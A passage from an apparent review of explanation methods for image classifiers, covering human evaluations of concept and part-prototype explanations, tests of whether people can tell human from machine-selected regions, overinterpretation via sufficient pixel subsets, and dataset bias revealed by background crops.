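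Thirty participants answered ten intruder questions with five masked pictures each and got 88 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. They then named concepts from three masked pictures, and everyone named them correctly even though the visible areas were small. Finally, they said whether they agreed with labels that others had given, and agreement was above 91 per cent for every question. This can't be compared with ACE's 56 per cent, because accepting somebody else's label is much easier than coming up with the same one.

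Agreement was lowest for dog breeds, where people disagreed about which type of animal they were looking at. In a separate analysis of ten breeds, the vectors responded mostly to the dogs' heads. A region can help a network tell breeds apart and still be hard for people to name. For example, upright ears help distinguish a dingo from a beagle, whose ears are long and hang down, but someone who sees only an ear and some fur may not be sure that the animal is a dog.

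Whether a vector seems coherent can depend on which pictures people see. The vector for police vans responded to tyres and police lettering, but also to the chests of dogs. Someone who looked only at pictures of vans would have found it coherent. Graziani and colleagues dealt with this by clustering the pictures that activated the vector most and giving each cluster its own vector, one for the police logo and one for dog fur.

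They also tested whether the network needs the concepts. Covering the regions of the five most important concepts reduced accuracy by at least 80 per cent in 962 of the 1,000 classes. Masks can cause errors by themselves, so the team also left the pictures unchanged and set to zero the network weights most closely tied to each concept. Doing this for the top five concepts lowered accuracy on new pictures from 76.2 to 67.6 per cent, while removing random weights lowered it to 73.4 per cent. The concepts do matter, but much less than the covering test suggests.

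### Whether matched patches look alike

Part-prototype classifiers, such as the ProtoPNet that Dawoud and colleagues tested, learn typical parts, called prototypes, and match each one to the region of a new picture whose activations are closest to it. The explanation is that the region looks like the prototype, which makes sense to people only if they also think the two look alike.

Early evidence suggested that people's judgments of similarity often don't match the network's. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate the similarity of patches that the networks had matched in pictures of birds. For ProtoTree, which checks for one prototype after another in a decision tree, the ratings had a correlation of just 0.06 with the network's similarity scores. For ProtoPNet, there was no significant relation either.

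In *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers* (2023), Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili objected that people use rating scales inconsistently. They also pointed out that the rectangles Kim and colleagues drew around patches can include much more than the network responded to. In one of their examples, the network had responded to the background, but the rectangle also included part of the subject. They instead outlined the exact area the network responded to and replaced the ratings with simple choices.

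They tested six part-prototype classifiers and ACE on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. Online workers saw two patches from different methods and chose the good one, or answered "Both" or "None". A good patch had to contain parts that identify the subject, and nothing else. The instructions told workers to imagine someone pointing at the patch and saying that the picture shows a bird because of this part. In another task, workers saw two pairs of matched patches and chose the pair whose patches were conceptually similar, or again answered "Both" or "None". ACE doesn't match patches to new pictures, so each of its pairs consisted of two segments from the same cluster.

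| Method | Patches that workers accepted | Matched pairs that workers found similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |

For every method, workers accepted more than half of the patches but judged fewer than half of the pairs similar. The wording may have lowered the similarity figures, because it asked which of two pairs was more alike. But if workers had always chosen exactly one pair, the average would have been 50 per cent. It was about 36 per cent, so they must have answered "None" considerably more often than "Both".

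Davoodi and colleagues attribute the low similarity to how the network classifies images. A region only has to be closer to a prototype of the right class than to those of the other classes, even if the match is poor. When they trained TesNet to tell the seven groups of cats and dogs apart with one prototype per group, it was right about 88 per cent of the time, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. More prototypes make a good match more likely, but people cannot keep track of hundreds of them.

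ACE did much worse here than in its original tests, where people had found the intruder almost every time. The difference in questions is probably part of the reason, because five segments can be more like each other than like an intruder even if no two are strikingly similar. The pictures also differed, since most classes in the 2023 study were bird species and car models.

People could predict what a classifier would decide despite poor matches. Davoodi and colleagues showed workers the ten most active prototypes for a picture, each with its match, a confidence value and a class number, and asked which class the network had chosen. Workers were right 96 per cent of the time for ProtoPNet and 49 per cent for ProtoPool, whose prototypes can belong to several classes. They could probably have answered from the numbers alone, so the result is weak evidence about whether the patches made sense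 to them. The task also left out pictures for which ten prototypes weren't enough to reproduce the network's decision.

In a more recent test, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, showed 120 people examples of a concept and a new picture with four marked regions, and asked which region corresponded to the concept. The correct answer was the region the model had matched to it. Participants chose correctly 69 per cent of the time for DisParQ, a method that assigns every location in a picture to exactly one concept, compared with 60 per cent for PIP-Net and 52 per cent for CFM, two older methods. Guessing would give at most 25 per cent.

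The same participants rated how consistently each concept showed the same feature. For PartImageNet, the most varied of the three picture collections, they gave all three methods similarly low ratings, although they chose the right region more often with DisParQ (69 per cent of the time) than with PIP-Net (53 per cent). Pardyl and colleagues also warn that even visually coherent concepts may reflect spurious correlations in the training data.

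### Animals and their anatomy

People may prefer an explanation because it marks the part they would have chosen themselves. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey from Zofia Frackowiak's master's thesis. The survey used photographs of ten familiar animals, including elephants, zebras and hippos. For each photograph, the 148 respondents saw up to six explanations without the names of the methods and chose up to two as the best. They also said which anatomical features mattered most for recognising the animal.

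ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. RISE is an attribution method that hides random parts of a picture and records how the network's output changes. ProtoPNet scored highest for most animals, by the largest margins for zebras, pandas and tigers. ACE scored highest for bison and nearly tied for elephants. ProtoPNet also came out ahead of ACE in the study by Davoodi and colleagues, which used a different task and different participants.

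Respondents' preferences were related to the features they had named. ACE's points correlated most strongly with the elephant's trunk, while ProtoPNet's points correlated with the mouths of hippos and the stripes of tigers and zebras. This fits the idea that people look for the part they have in mind and choose the explanation that marks it. The correlation doesn't show that the network used the trunk, and respondents couldn't know whether it did.

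Respondents who had used explanation methods before preferred ProtoPNet more strongly, while those who hadn't preferred ACE. The reason can't be determined from the survey. Experienced users may have recognised the style of a method they knew, although Frackowiak had redrawn all the explanations with the same coloured outline after the original formats confused people in a pilot study. Stefanowski reports no significant differences between other groups of respondents.

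### Size, context and parts with names

Patches can be too small or too large. Davoodi and colleagues think Deformable ProtoPNet did poorly because its patches are tiny and contain little information, and that ProtoPool did poorly because its patches are too broad. Small patches also make matches look worse, since they leave out surroundings that might happen to be similar. But everyone in the study by Graziani and colleagues could name concepts from small visible areas, so a small patch can be enough if it contains the right thing. None of these studies varied patch size while keeping the content the same, so they don't establish a best size.

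People can identify a segment more easily when they see its context. ACE's participants saw the whole photograph next to each segment, but the people who rated XRAI's cut-out pieces of offices did not. People are less likely to find a patch meaningful when the patch itself shows the surroundings instead of the subject. SPARROW's prototypes often showed background that recurs in many pictures, and workers accepted fewer of them than of the patches from any other method, partly because the instructions ruled out anything that wasn't an identifying part of the subject.

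A segment can be easy to name and still fail that rule. A patch of asphalt could pass all three of the original ACE tests, because it matches other patches of asphalt, looks more orderly than random scraps and has an obvious name. The workers in the 2023 study would reject it, since nobody would say that a picture shows a police van because of the road. The parts people favoured in the animal survey, such as a trunk or stripes, have a name and also identify the animal.

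## Whether people can tell who selected a region

The people who judged ACE clusters, prototypes and outlined elephants did not have to say whether a person or a program had chosen each region. Deciding who chose a region is a source judgement, which is easy to confuse with recognising the region or rating it. Someone who sees a piece of a white tower with the rest of the photograph hidden may recognise a lighthouse, think the piece is a good or poor choice for showing one, and guess that a person picked it. They can succeed at any one of these without the others. A newcomer can recognise the lighthouse with no idea who chose the piece, and a specialist may identify an XRAI segment by its typical edges even when it shows nothing recognisable.

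Müller and colleagues measured recognition and ratings in their segment experiments, but did not ask people to judge who had selected each segment. People made fewer errors with human segments overall, but this doesn't show that they could have identified those segments as human. The few experiments that did ask for such judgements help to show why.

### Highlighted words in film reviews

The most direct test of explanations used text rather than images. In *A Turing Test for Transparency*, Biessmann and Treu (2021) adapted Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's. Their machine was a logistic regression, a simple model that classified film reviews as positive or negative by adding up a weight for each word. They trained it on 25,000 reviews, and it reached a precision and recall of 0.87 on another 25,000. For the experiment they chose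 50 reviews, of which the model classified 80 per cent correctly.

To explain a classification, they scored each word by its covariance with the model's probability for the class, which measures how strongly the two rise and fall together across reviews. They then highlighted the three most relevant words.

The judges were 145 online workers. They first classified reviews as positive or negative and marked the three words that mattered most for their decision. Each worker then saw five new reviews, each with a prediction and three highlighted words, and had to say whether these came from a human participant or from the model. Biessmann and Treu excluded 12 workers who had classified fewer than 60 per cent of their reviews correctly, which left 133.

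These workers named the right source 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. They correctly identified 56 per cent of the human explanations and 50 per cent of the machine ones. Biessmann and Treu conclude that the machine explanations passed the test. They report no significance test against chance, but with 670 judgements the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the workers may have been slightly able to tell the two apart. The experiment also can't show whether a few workers were good at it, because each made only five judgements and nearly one in five people guessing would get at least four right.

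People and the model often chose the same words, such as "superb" and "excellent" in positive reviews and "horrible" and "worst" in negative ones. A word that both would choose doesn't show who chose it. Clear-cut reviews probably contain a few obvious words that everyone picks, which may be why workers did somewhat worse on reviews that most people classified correctly (the correlation across reviews was −0.29). Where the choices differed, the model sometimes picked words that express no opinion, such as "family", "thing" and "premise".

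The words contained clues that people missed. Biessmann and Treu trained the same kind of model to judge who had selected the words, and when trained on more than 30 reviews, it was slightly but significantly more accurate than the workers.

The workers may also have had a clue besides the highlighted words. Biessmann and Treu discarded human explanations with wrong classifications, but they don't mention discarding the model's errors. If they kept those errors, a wrong classification would have been a sign that the explanation came from the model.

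### Why Biessmann and Treu want explanations to be detectable

Biessmann and Treu see a passed test as an achievement for explanation methods that also raises an ethical problem, because someone who can't tell that an explanation came from a machine may trust it for the wrong reason. They cite evidence that people trust other people more than algorithms, even when they know that the algorithm performs better, and that people follow a program's wrong predictions if the explanation seems intuitive or human.

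The experiment supports only part of this argument. It measured detection, not trust, so it doesn't show that workers who mistook machine explanations for human ones relied on them more. In most software, a label could also tell users where an explanation came from. Detectability matters more if a human-looking explanation still influences people who have read the label. Testing that would require a different experiment. Passing the test also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model, because a program that copied people's highlights would pass even if those highlights described the model badly.

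### Sensitivity and bias

Accuracy is a poor measure of source judgements because it mixes a judge's ability with a judge's habits. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every segment gives the judge an impression of how human it looks. These impressions vary from segment to segment and form one bell curve for human segments and another for machine segments. The judge answers "human" whenever the impression is above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

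$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of human segments that the judge calls human, and $F$ is the share of machine segments that the judge calls human. The function $z$ turns a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left.

Suppose judges answer "human" to 60 per cent of the human segments and 50 per cent of the machine segments. Then $z(0.6)$ is about 0.25 and $z(0.5)$ is 0, so the sensitivity, which is the difference between them, is about 0.25. Two bell curves whose means are 0.25 standard deviations apart overlap by about 90 per cent. With equal numbers of both kinds of segment, these judges are right 55 per cent of the time.

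A judge who answers "human" to 40 per cent of the human segments and 31 per cent of the machine ones has almost the same sensitivity as a judge who answers "human" to 96 and 93.3 per cent, but the second judge is right only 51 per cent of the time. An accuracy close to 50 per cent can therefore come from a judge who can't tell the sources apart or from one who can tell them apart slightly but nearly always gives the same answer. Biessmann and Treu's workers did not strongly favour either answer. They answered "human" to 56 per cent of the human segments and 50 per cent of the machine ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.15.

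### Regions and eye movements

There seems to be no published experiment in which laypeople judge whether a person or a method such as Grad-CAM, XRAI or SHAP selected an image segment. The closest is a test by Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*. They built AdaptiveNN, a network that processes a coarse version of a picture and then a few small square regions in full detail, choosing each region based on what it has already processed. They trained it to classify ImageNet pictures without data on human gaze.

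The human regions came from an existing collection of pictures that about 60 people had each looked at freely for five seconds. Three regions per picture were drawn at random from the places where these people had looked, and the network selected three of its own. In each trial, 39 judges compared three pictures showing human regions with three showing the network's, and had to say which set of regions came from a machine.

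Judges were right only 50 to 51 per cent of the time. In some trials, both groups showed human regions without the judges knowing, and judges chose the group standing in for the machine's 49 to 50 per cent of the time, as expected from guessing. When the researchers replaced the network's regions with random ones, accuracy rose to at least 80 per cent, so the judges were paying attention and had some idea of where people look. Each judge did 36 trials of each type, about 1,400 in all, so this result is more precise than the one for film reviews. Choosing between two items is also easier than judging one at a time. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.25 would be right 57 per cent of the time even when comparing just one item from each source, so the sensitivity here was probably well below that.

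The result may not apply to attribution methods. Wang and colleagues also scored how well regions chosen in different ways matched the whole group's gaze, on a scale where random regions score 0 and an average single viewer's regions score 1. AdaptiveNN scored above 1, but regions based on class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, scored no more than 0.4 and were generally not significantly better than random. Since judges could usually spot random regions, they might have spotted the class activation map regions too. The human regions were also somewhat artificial, because they came from the combined gaze of 60 people, which removes the order and quirks of any one person's eye movements.

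Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2025), from Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard Medical School, ran more than 72,000 trials with 1,916 human judges on six language and vision tasks in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* In one task, judges saw a sequence of eye movements on a picture and said whether it came from a person or a computer model. The human eye movements came from people who had either looked at the picture freely or searched it for a particular object.

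Judges called 63 per cent of the human eye movements human, and 50 per cent of the machine ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.33. The rate varied a lot between models and was highest, at 57 per cent, for a model of visual search called IVSN.

The judges seem to have noticed a strange pattern of eye movements more easily than a poor fit between the gaze and the picture. They did no better than chance when the researchers laid identical eye movements over different pictures, but they recognised the supposed gaze as artificial 82 per cent of the time when it stayed on a single random spot. A simple program was much better than the judges at telling human sequences from machine ones. Using only the coordinates of the first ten fixations, it identified 79 per cent of the human sequences and 80 per cent of the machine ones, although it too had trouble with IVSN.

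After a training phase in which judges learned whether each answer was right, their accuracy rose from 57.5 to 62 per cent, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. People with expertise in AI were better judges than others.

Segments could be easier to judge than eye movements, because they show part of the image and most people have never seen a recording of anyone's gaze. But a segment's form can reveal its source, so a judge could learn to tell gaze blobs from XRAI patches without considering whether a person would have chosen what they show.

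### When judges rate instead of naming the source

In *From Scene to Object* (2026), Ke, Jiang and colleagues trained a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, to predict where drivers look. Twenty people then judged whether heat maps laid over road scenes came from a human. Sixty of the maps showed real drivers' gaze and 60 came from the model. The participants judged 88 per cent of the model's maps to be human, but only 56 per cent of the real ones.

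Guessing would have made them right half the time, but they were right on only about a third of the maps. Their sensitivity was −1.04, much further from zero than in either of the other two tests that asked about one item at a time:

| Study | What people judged | Human items called human | Machine items called human | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biessmann and Treu | Highlighted words | 56% | 50% | 0.15 |
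| Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues | Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Ke and colleagues | Drivers' gaze maps | 56% | 88% | −1.04 |

Judges who could see no difference between the human and machine maps would have scored about zero, but these judges saw a difference and attached the labels the wrong way round. Ke and colleagues describe the 56 per cent as a sign of a basic but reliable intuition for human attention, which can't be right when the judges called the machine maps human far more often. Their other suggestion, that the model's maps looked more rational than the real ones, is more convincing. The task encouraged judges to go by this, because they had to say whether each map fitted the way a real driver thinks. In effect, they rated how sensible each map looked and called the sensible ones human.

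The same thing could happen with segments, and it could just as easily make judges look skilled. In Müller and colleagues' second experiment, people failed to recognise roughly 8 per cent of the gaze segments of objects and 30 per cent of the Grad-CAM ones. A judge who knows nothing about how either kind is made might attribute only the unrecognisable segments to the machine. This judge would call 92 per cent of the gaze segments and 70 per cent of the Grad-CAM segments human, for a sensitivity of 0.88. A judge who expects computers to be precise and people to be sloppy might give the opposite answers and score −0.88. For indoor images, where people recognised gaze and Grad-CAM segments about equally well, both judges would score close to zero. None of these scores would measure knowledge of how people choose regions.

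Ratings can also differ between sources when raters aren't thinking about the source. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) again used text. In the study, 40 people answered questions about short passages and explained their answers in writing or by highlighting words. A language model, BERT, answered the same questions, and two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and a version of LRP, scored how much it had relied on each word. People had highlighted about 15 words on average, so the study showed only the 15 top-scoring words from each method.

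Another 136 people then judged whether given answers, half of them wrong, were correct. Each person saw one kind of explanation or none, and the researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI. On a five-point scale, people rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than those from Integrated Gradients. But they rated highlights of only the answer about as helpful as the human ones, so the human highlights may have seemed better mainly because they pointed to the answer.

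The highlights rated more helpful didn't improve performance. People judged 72 per cent of the answers correctly with human highlights, 81 per cent with Integrated Gradients and 79 per cent with no highlights. These differences weren't significant, but with only 15 or 16 people per group, the study could have missed a real effect. The ratings show that people noticed a difference between human and machine highlights, but not that they would have known which was which, since every participant believed that a machine had made all the highlights.

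Medical researchers sometimes use the name "Turing test" for a task in which people rate results without judging whether a human or a computer produced them. In radiotherapy, doctors outline tumours and organs on scans, and programs can now do the same. *An Adversarial Deep-Learning-Based Model for Cervical Cancer CTV Segmentation* describes a "Turing imitation test" in which nine cancer specialists saw a doctor's outline and a program's outline on the same scan and chose the better one for clinical use. The researchers limited the time to 30 seconds so that the specialists wouldn't look for clues about the source. In *Feasibility of Continual Deep Learning-Based Segmentation for Personalized Adaptive Radiation Therapy*, 26 specialists judged whether a human or a computer had drawn an outline. In separate questions, they chose which of two outlines they preferred and judged whether an outline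 contained a major error. *Automated Organ Segmentation for Radiation Therapy* also used separate questions for source and preference.

### A test with matched segments

To test whether people can recognise segments that other people selected, an experimenter would have to remove other differences between those segments and the ones an attribution method selected. The experimenter could start by pairing one segment of each kind from the same photograph, each covering 5 per cent of the picture. The experimenter would have to exclude pairs whose segments overlap almost completely, because it is impossible to tell which source each segment came from.

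The next step is to match the form of the two segments in each pair, so that they have the same number of pieces and are about equally compact. Redrawing every segment as equal-sized soft discs around its most important points would remove the edges typical of each method. Some traces may remain. A simple program trained only on the outlines, with the picture blacked out, could check for them. If it can still identify the source, people might be using the same clues.

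To match segments on how recognisable they are, the experimenter needs a separate group of people who see each segment and name the class without help. The experimenter would keep only pairs whose two segments this group recognises about equally often and equally fast. A third group could rate how well each segment shows the class, so that the pairs can be matched on this too. Each question needs different people, because someone who has just rated a segment as poor may repeat that opinion when judging who selected it.

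New judges would then see one segment at a time and say only whether a person or a program had chosen it. They would need to know which task the person had done, since the choice depends on it. Mixing in random segments, as Wang and colleagues did in their test, would show whether the judges were trying. Suppose the true sensitivity were 0.25, with judges answering "human" for 60 per cent of the segments chosen by people and 50 per cent of those chosen by the program. The experiment would then need nearly 400 independent judgements of each kind of segment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would also need many photographs, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual lighthouses.

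On objects, matched pairs wouldn't represent what a user normally sees, because the Grad-CAM segments that people recognise as easily as human ones are the method's best. The experimenter should also test an unmatched set. If judges did well on the unmatched segments but scored zero on the matched ones, they were relying on quality or form. If they still did well on the matched ones, they must be detecting something about which parts of a picture people choose. A clearly negative score, like that of the driving judges, would mean that they could see a difference but had the wrong idea of what a human choice looks like, and a round of feedback might turn it positive.

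## Regions that satisfy a network and mean nothing to people

In Müller and colleagues' experiments, people recognised offices and dining rooms from segments too small for the network to classify. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, showed that, conversely, a network can classify a picture with near-total confidence from a few scattered pixels in which people can make out very little.

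Overinterpretation occurs when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that have no meaningful content. It is harder to notice than memorisation, which an ordinary accuracy test reveals because the network does badly on new pictures. Test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, so they may contain the same patterns that an overinterpreting classifier relies on. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on rulers, which appeared in photographs when a dermatologist already suspected cancer.

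### Searching for the smallest set of pixels

The search method comes from Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*. Let $f(x)$ be the network's confidence in the class it predicts for picture $x$, and let $x_S$ be the same picture with every pixel outside the set $S$ masked. For a chosen threshold $\tau$, $S$ is a sufficient input subset if

$$f(x_S) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_{S'}) < \tau \ \text{ for every } S' \subsetneq S$$

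The pixels in $S$ are enough by themselves, and no smaller subset of them is. The method masks a pixel by replacing it with the average value over all images, which affected predictions less than using zeros did.

A picture has too many subsets of pixels to test them all, so the method uses backward selection. It masks each visible pixel in turn, measures the network's confidence, and permanently masks the pixel whose removal leaves the confidence highest. It repeats this until every pixel is masked. Then it restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.

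Suppose a picture has five pixels, A to E, and the threshold is 0.9:

| Visible pixels | Confidence now | Confidence if the next pixel masked is... | Pixel masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.97 | A 0.96, B 0.98, C 0.70, D 0.95, E 0.60 | B |
| A, C, D, E | 0.98 | A 0.88, C 0.55, D 0.86, E 0.50 | A |
| C, D, E | 0.88 | C 0.40, D 0.93, E 0.45 | D |
| C, E | 0.93 | C 0.35, E 0.30 | C |
| E | 0.35 | E 0.10 | E |

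Restoring E gives a confidence of 0.35, and restoring C as well gives 0.93, so the sufficient input subset is C and E. Removing A had lowered the confidence below the threshold, and removing D had brought it back above. A search that stopped at the first drop would have kept four pixels, so the method always continues to the end.

The result is only approximately minimal. The method guarantees that no single pixel can be dropped from the set, but there may be a smaller set that it did not test. It can also mask the set and search the rest of the picture for another, repeating this until the remaining pixels no longer reach the threshold.

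The five-pixel search takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 runs of the network. An ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels would take about 4 billion. For these pictures, Carter and colleagues therefore wrote a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS. It gives every pixel a mask value in a grid $M$, from 0 for visible to 1 for masked, and computes the gradient

$$\nabla_M f\big(x \odot (1-M)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel. The gradient estimates how the confidence would change if each pixel faded slightly. The program masks the 100 pixels with the highest values, whose loss should do the least harm, and then recalculates. This takes about 900 rounds per picture. A small fade is an imperfect guide to complete removal, so the final set may be larger than necessary. But it always suffices, because the program checks it on the network.

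### Fifty pixels from a small photograph

Carter and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, ships and birds. On pictures that a network classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, an average of 2.2 to 2.5 per cent of the pixels, about 25, was enough to keep that confidence.

They also kept the last 5 per cent of pixels (51 pixels) that the search left in every test picture. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its last two columns are for new networks that they trained and tested only on sparse pictures.

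| Network | Whole pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network, selected 5% | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The original networks classified the selected pixels about as accurately as the whole pictures, and with slightly higher confidence. Their accuracy on random pixels was no better than chance.

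Four volunteers then tried to classify 100 of the pictures, first with 5 per cent of the pixels visible, then 30, then 50. They were right 19, 40 and 68 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, and people get about 94 per cent right on whole CIFAR-10 pictures. Carter and colleagues think the volunteers beat chance at 5 per cent visibility by using colour cues, since blue suggests an airplane, a ship or a bird.

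The test shows that people can't recognise these subsets, but not why. The volunteers saw 51 scattered dots, whereas a 5 per cent segment in Müller and colleagues' experiments had about 52,400 pixels, mostly in connected pieces. The volunteers might have done just as badly with 51 random pixels, or with 51 dots that all lay on the animal's face. Without these comparisons, we can't tell whether the selected pixels miss the meaningful parts of the picture or whether people can't read those parts as scattered dots.

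### Border pixels in ImageNet

On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used an Inception v3 that other researchers had trained. For pictures it classified with at least 90 per cent confidence, an average of 9 per cent of the pixels was enough to keep that confidence, but English foxhounds needed 40 per cent and bearskin hats 1 per cent.

In a random sample of 1,000 pictures, the sufficient pixels were concentrated along the borders, although the object is usually near the centre. They traced the plate and the table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and lay in the sky for a traffic light. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds and could fail on pictures of other round things on tables.

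The concentration of pixels at the borders may partly result from the search method, however. On CIFAR-10, the gradient search also favoured the edges, whereas the slower search had found equally sufficient pixels elsewhere. For ResNet20, though, the slower search favoured the bottom edge until Carter and colleagues made it break ties at random, which moved the pixels towards the centre. They point out that every set is sufficient, whichever search found it. But a picture can contain several sufficient sets, so a map of border pixels doesn't show that the network normally uses the border more than the centre.

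### Whether the confidence is an artefact

A picture that is 95 per cent blank is unlike anything in these networks' training data, and networks can classify meaningless images with high confidence. There are also more than 10<sup>86</sup> ways to pick 51 pixels out of 1,024, and backward selection looks for one that keeps the confidence high. It may find a quirk of one network that has nothing to do with ships or birds.

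One result fits this objection well. A ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting weights reached 25.8 per cent on the same pixels. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that the pictures contain many different usable patterns and that each network learns some of them. It could equally mean that the patterns are specific to one network.

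Their reply to the objection is in the last two columns of the table. They trained new networks on only the selected pixels and tested them on selected pixels from new pictures, so the training pictures were as sparse as the test pictures. These networks were right 93 to 95 per cent of the time. On ImageNet, a new Inception v3 that received only a selected 10 per cent of each picture reached 71.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.2 per cent for the original on whole pictures. If the selected patterns were only quirks of the first network, unrelated to the class, a second network could not have learned from them to classify new pictures.

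This reply is weaker than the accuracy makes it seem, because the first network also chose the pixels in the test pictures. The search kept pixels that supported that network's prediction, so the choice of pixels may reveal the prediction, which was right more than nine times in ten. Carter and colleagues deliberately used the predicted class instead of the true one, which stops the true label from leaking for pictures the network got wrong but doesn't stop the prediction from leaking.

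The accuracy of networks trained on another network's selections suggests that this happened. New networks of all three designs reached 92.5 per cent with pixels that ResNet20 had selected, which matches ResNet20's own accuracy. With ResNet18's pixels, all three reached about 95 per cent, including a ResNet20, which reaches only 92.5 per cent with whole images. The accuracy seems to depend more on which network chose the pixels than on which network learned from them.

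Random pixels avoid this problem because no network chose them, so they are the safest evidence for the reply. New networks reached 50 to 54 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a random 5 per cent of each picture's pixels, about five times the chance level. On ImageNet, a random 10 per cent gave 64.5 per cent accuracy, not far below the 71.4 per cent for selected pixels. Sparse pixels therefore carry information about the class. But 10 per cent of an ImageNet picture is nearly 9,000 pixels spread over the whole scene. People might recognise a good deal from those too, but this was not tested because the volunteers saw only CIFAR-10 pictures.

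The new networks also do not show what the original ones use when the whole picture is visible. When Carter and colleagues gave whole CIFAR-10 pictures to the networks trained on selected pixels, accuracy fell to between 21 and 42 per cent. They accept that the new networks may rely on different features from the original ones, though some of the fall may have occurred because the new networks had not been trained on whole pictures.

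### Ensembles and missing pixels

Two changes made the sufficient sets larger. One was averaging the outputs of several networks in an ensemble. An ensemble of five ResNet18s reached 96.1 per cent accuracy, slightly more than one alone, and needed more pixels for a confident prediction. The other was input dropout, which deletes a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing. Dropout lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2 to 94.2 per cent but raised it from 75.1 to 80.4 per cent on pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage.

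Carter and colleagues regard larger pixel sets as a sign of less overinterpretation, because the volunteers did better when they saw more pixels. But people nearly always do better with more of a picture, and the volunteers never saw the sets from the ensembles or the dropout networks. An ensemble may need more pixels simply because the set has to work for several networks at once, each with its own quirks. The dropout result also fits the masking objection. Networks trained on incomplete pictures needed more pixels to reach high confidence, as we would expect if some of the original networks' confidence came from a lack of training on images with missing pixels.

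### Cropped backgrounds

An experimenter can avoid both the masking objection and the leak by cutting the same small square out of every picture and training a network on the squares alone. Lior Shamir and his colleagues have done this for years with parts of the picture that don't show the object. Dhar and Shamir (2021), in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets*, applied the method to convolutional networks, using medical pictures as well as pictures of faces and objects.

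The most striking result in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) comes from Yale Faces B, a face recognition dataset. They cropped a 20 by 20 pixel square from the top left corner of each photograph, which contained only blank background. A network trained on these squares identified the right person 87.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.57 per cent by chance. On corner squares from Kvasir, a dataset of images from inside the digestive tract, accuracy was 30.75 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance.

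If a program can identify a person from the blank wall behind them, the most likely explanation is that the photographs of each person share traces of how they were taken. Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, suggest that the light, the temperature of the camera's sensor or the photographer's habits may have differed between sessions. If a photographer finishes one object before starting the next, a program can learn to recognise the session rather than the object.

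Model and Shamir tested nine image collections with an older kind of program that computes 2,885 measures of texture, edges and brightness. The program reached 33.7 per cent accuracy on background corners from NEC Animals, whose pictures all have the same standard background, compared with 1.7 per cent by chance. The gains over chance were much smaller for collections of pictures from the internet, such as PASCAL (7.6 against 5.3 per cent).

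For most collections they cut the square from the middle of the picture, where it often showed part of the object, so not all of their figures concern backgrounds. In COIL-20, which has grey-scale pictures of 20 objects, the middle squares gave 81 per cent accuracy. Erukude and colleagues later got 28 per cent from the corners, though with a different classifier. Chance is 5 per cent in both cases. The shade of a cup's surface is genuine evidence about which of the 20 objects it is, even if people can't identify the cup from it.

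Model and Shamir tested whether the squares contained information about the objects themselves by training the program to tell cars from animals with squares from one collection, then testing it on squares from another. It was right 48 to 52 per cent of the time, which is what guessing would give, compared with 63 to 73 per cent when the training and test squares came from the same collection. The program had therefore learned a property of each collection rather than of cars or animals.

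*Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis of Cancer* (Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) applies the cropping test to 13 collections of cancer images and reports accuracies of up to 93 per cent. These results are less convincing than the face result because the paper compares every score with a chance level of 50 per cent, although many collections have far more pictures of one class than of the other. On one skin collection, all four networks scored exactly 93.42 per cent on all four corners, which is what they would score by giving every picture the more common label.

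Okonoda and colleagues repeated some tests with equal numbers of pictures per class, and accuracy on the skin squares was still often above 90 per cent. But in the equalised test on bowel tissue, Inception v3's scores are again what it would get by always giving the same answer if 81 per cent of the test pictures belonged to one class, so it is doubtful that the test pictures were really balanced.

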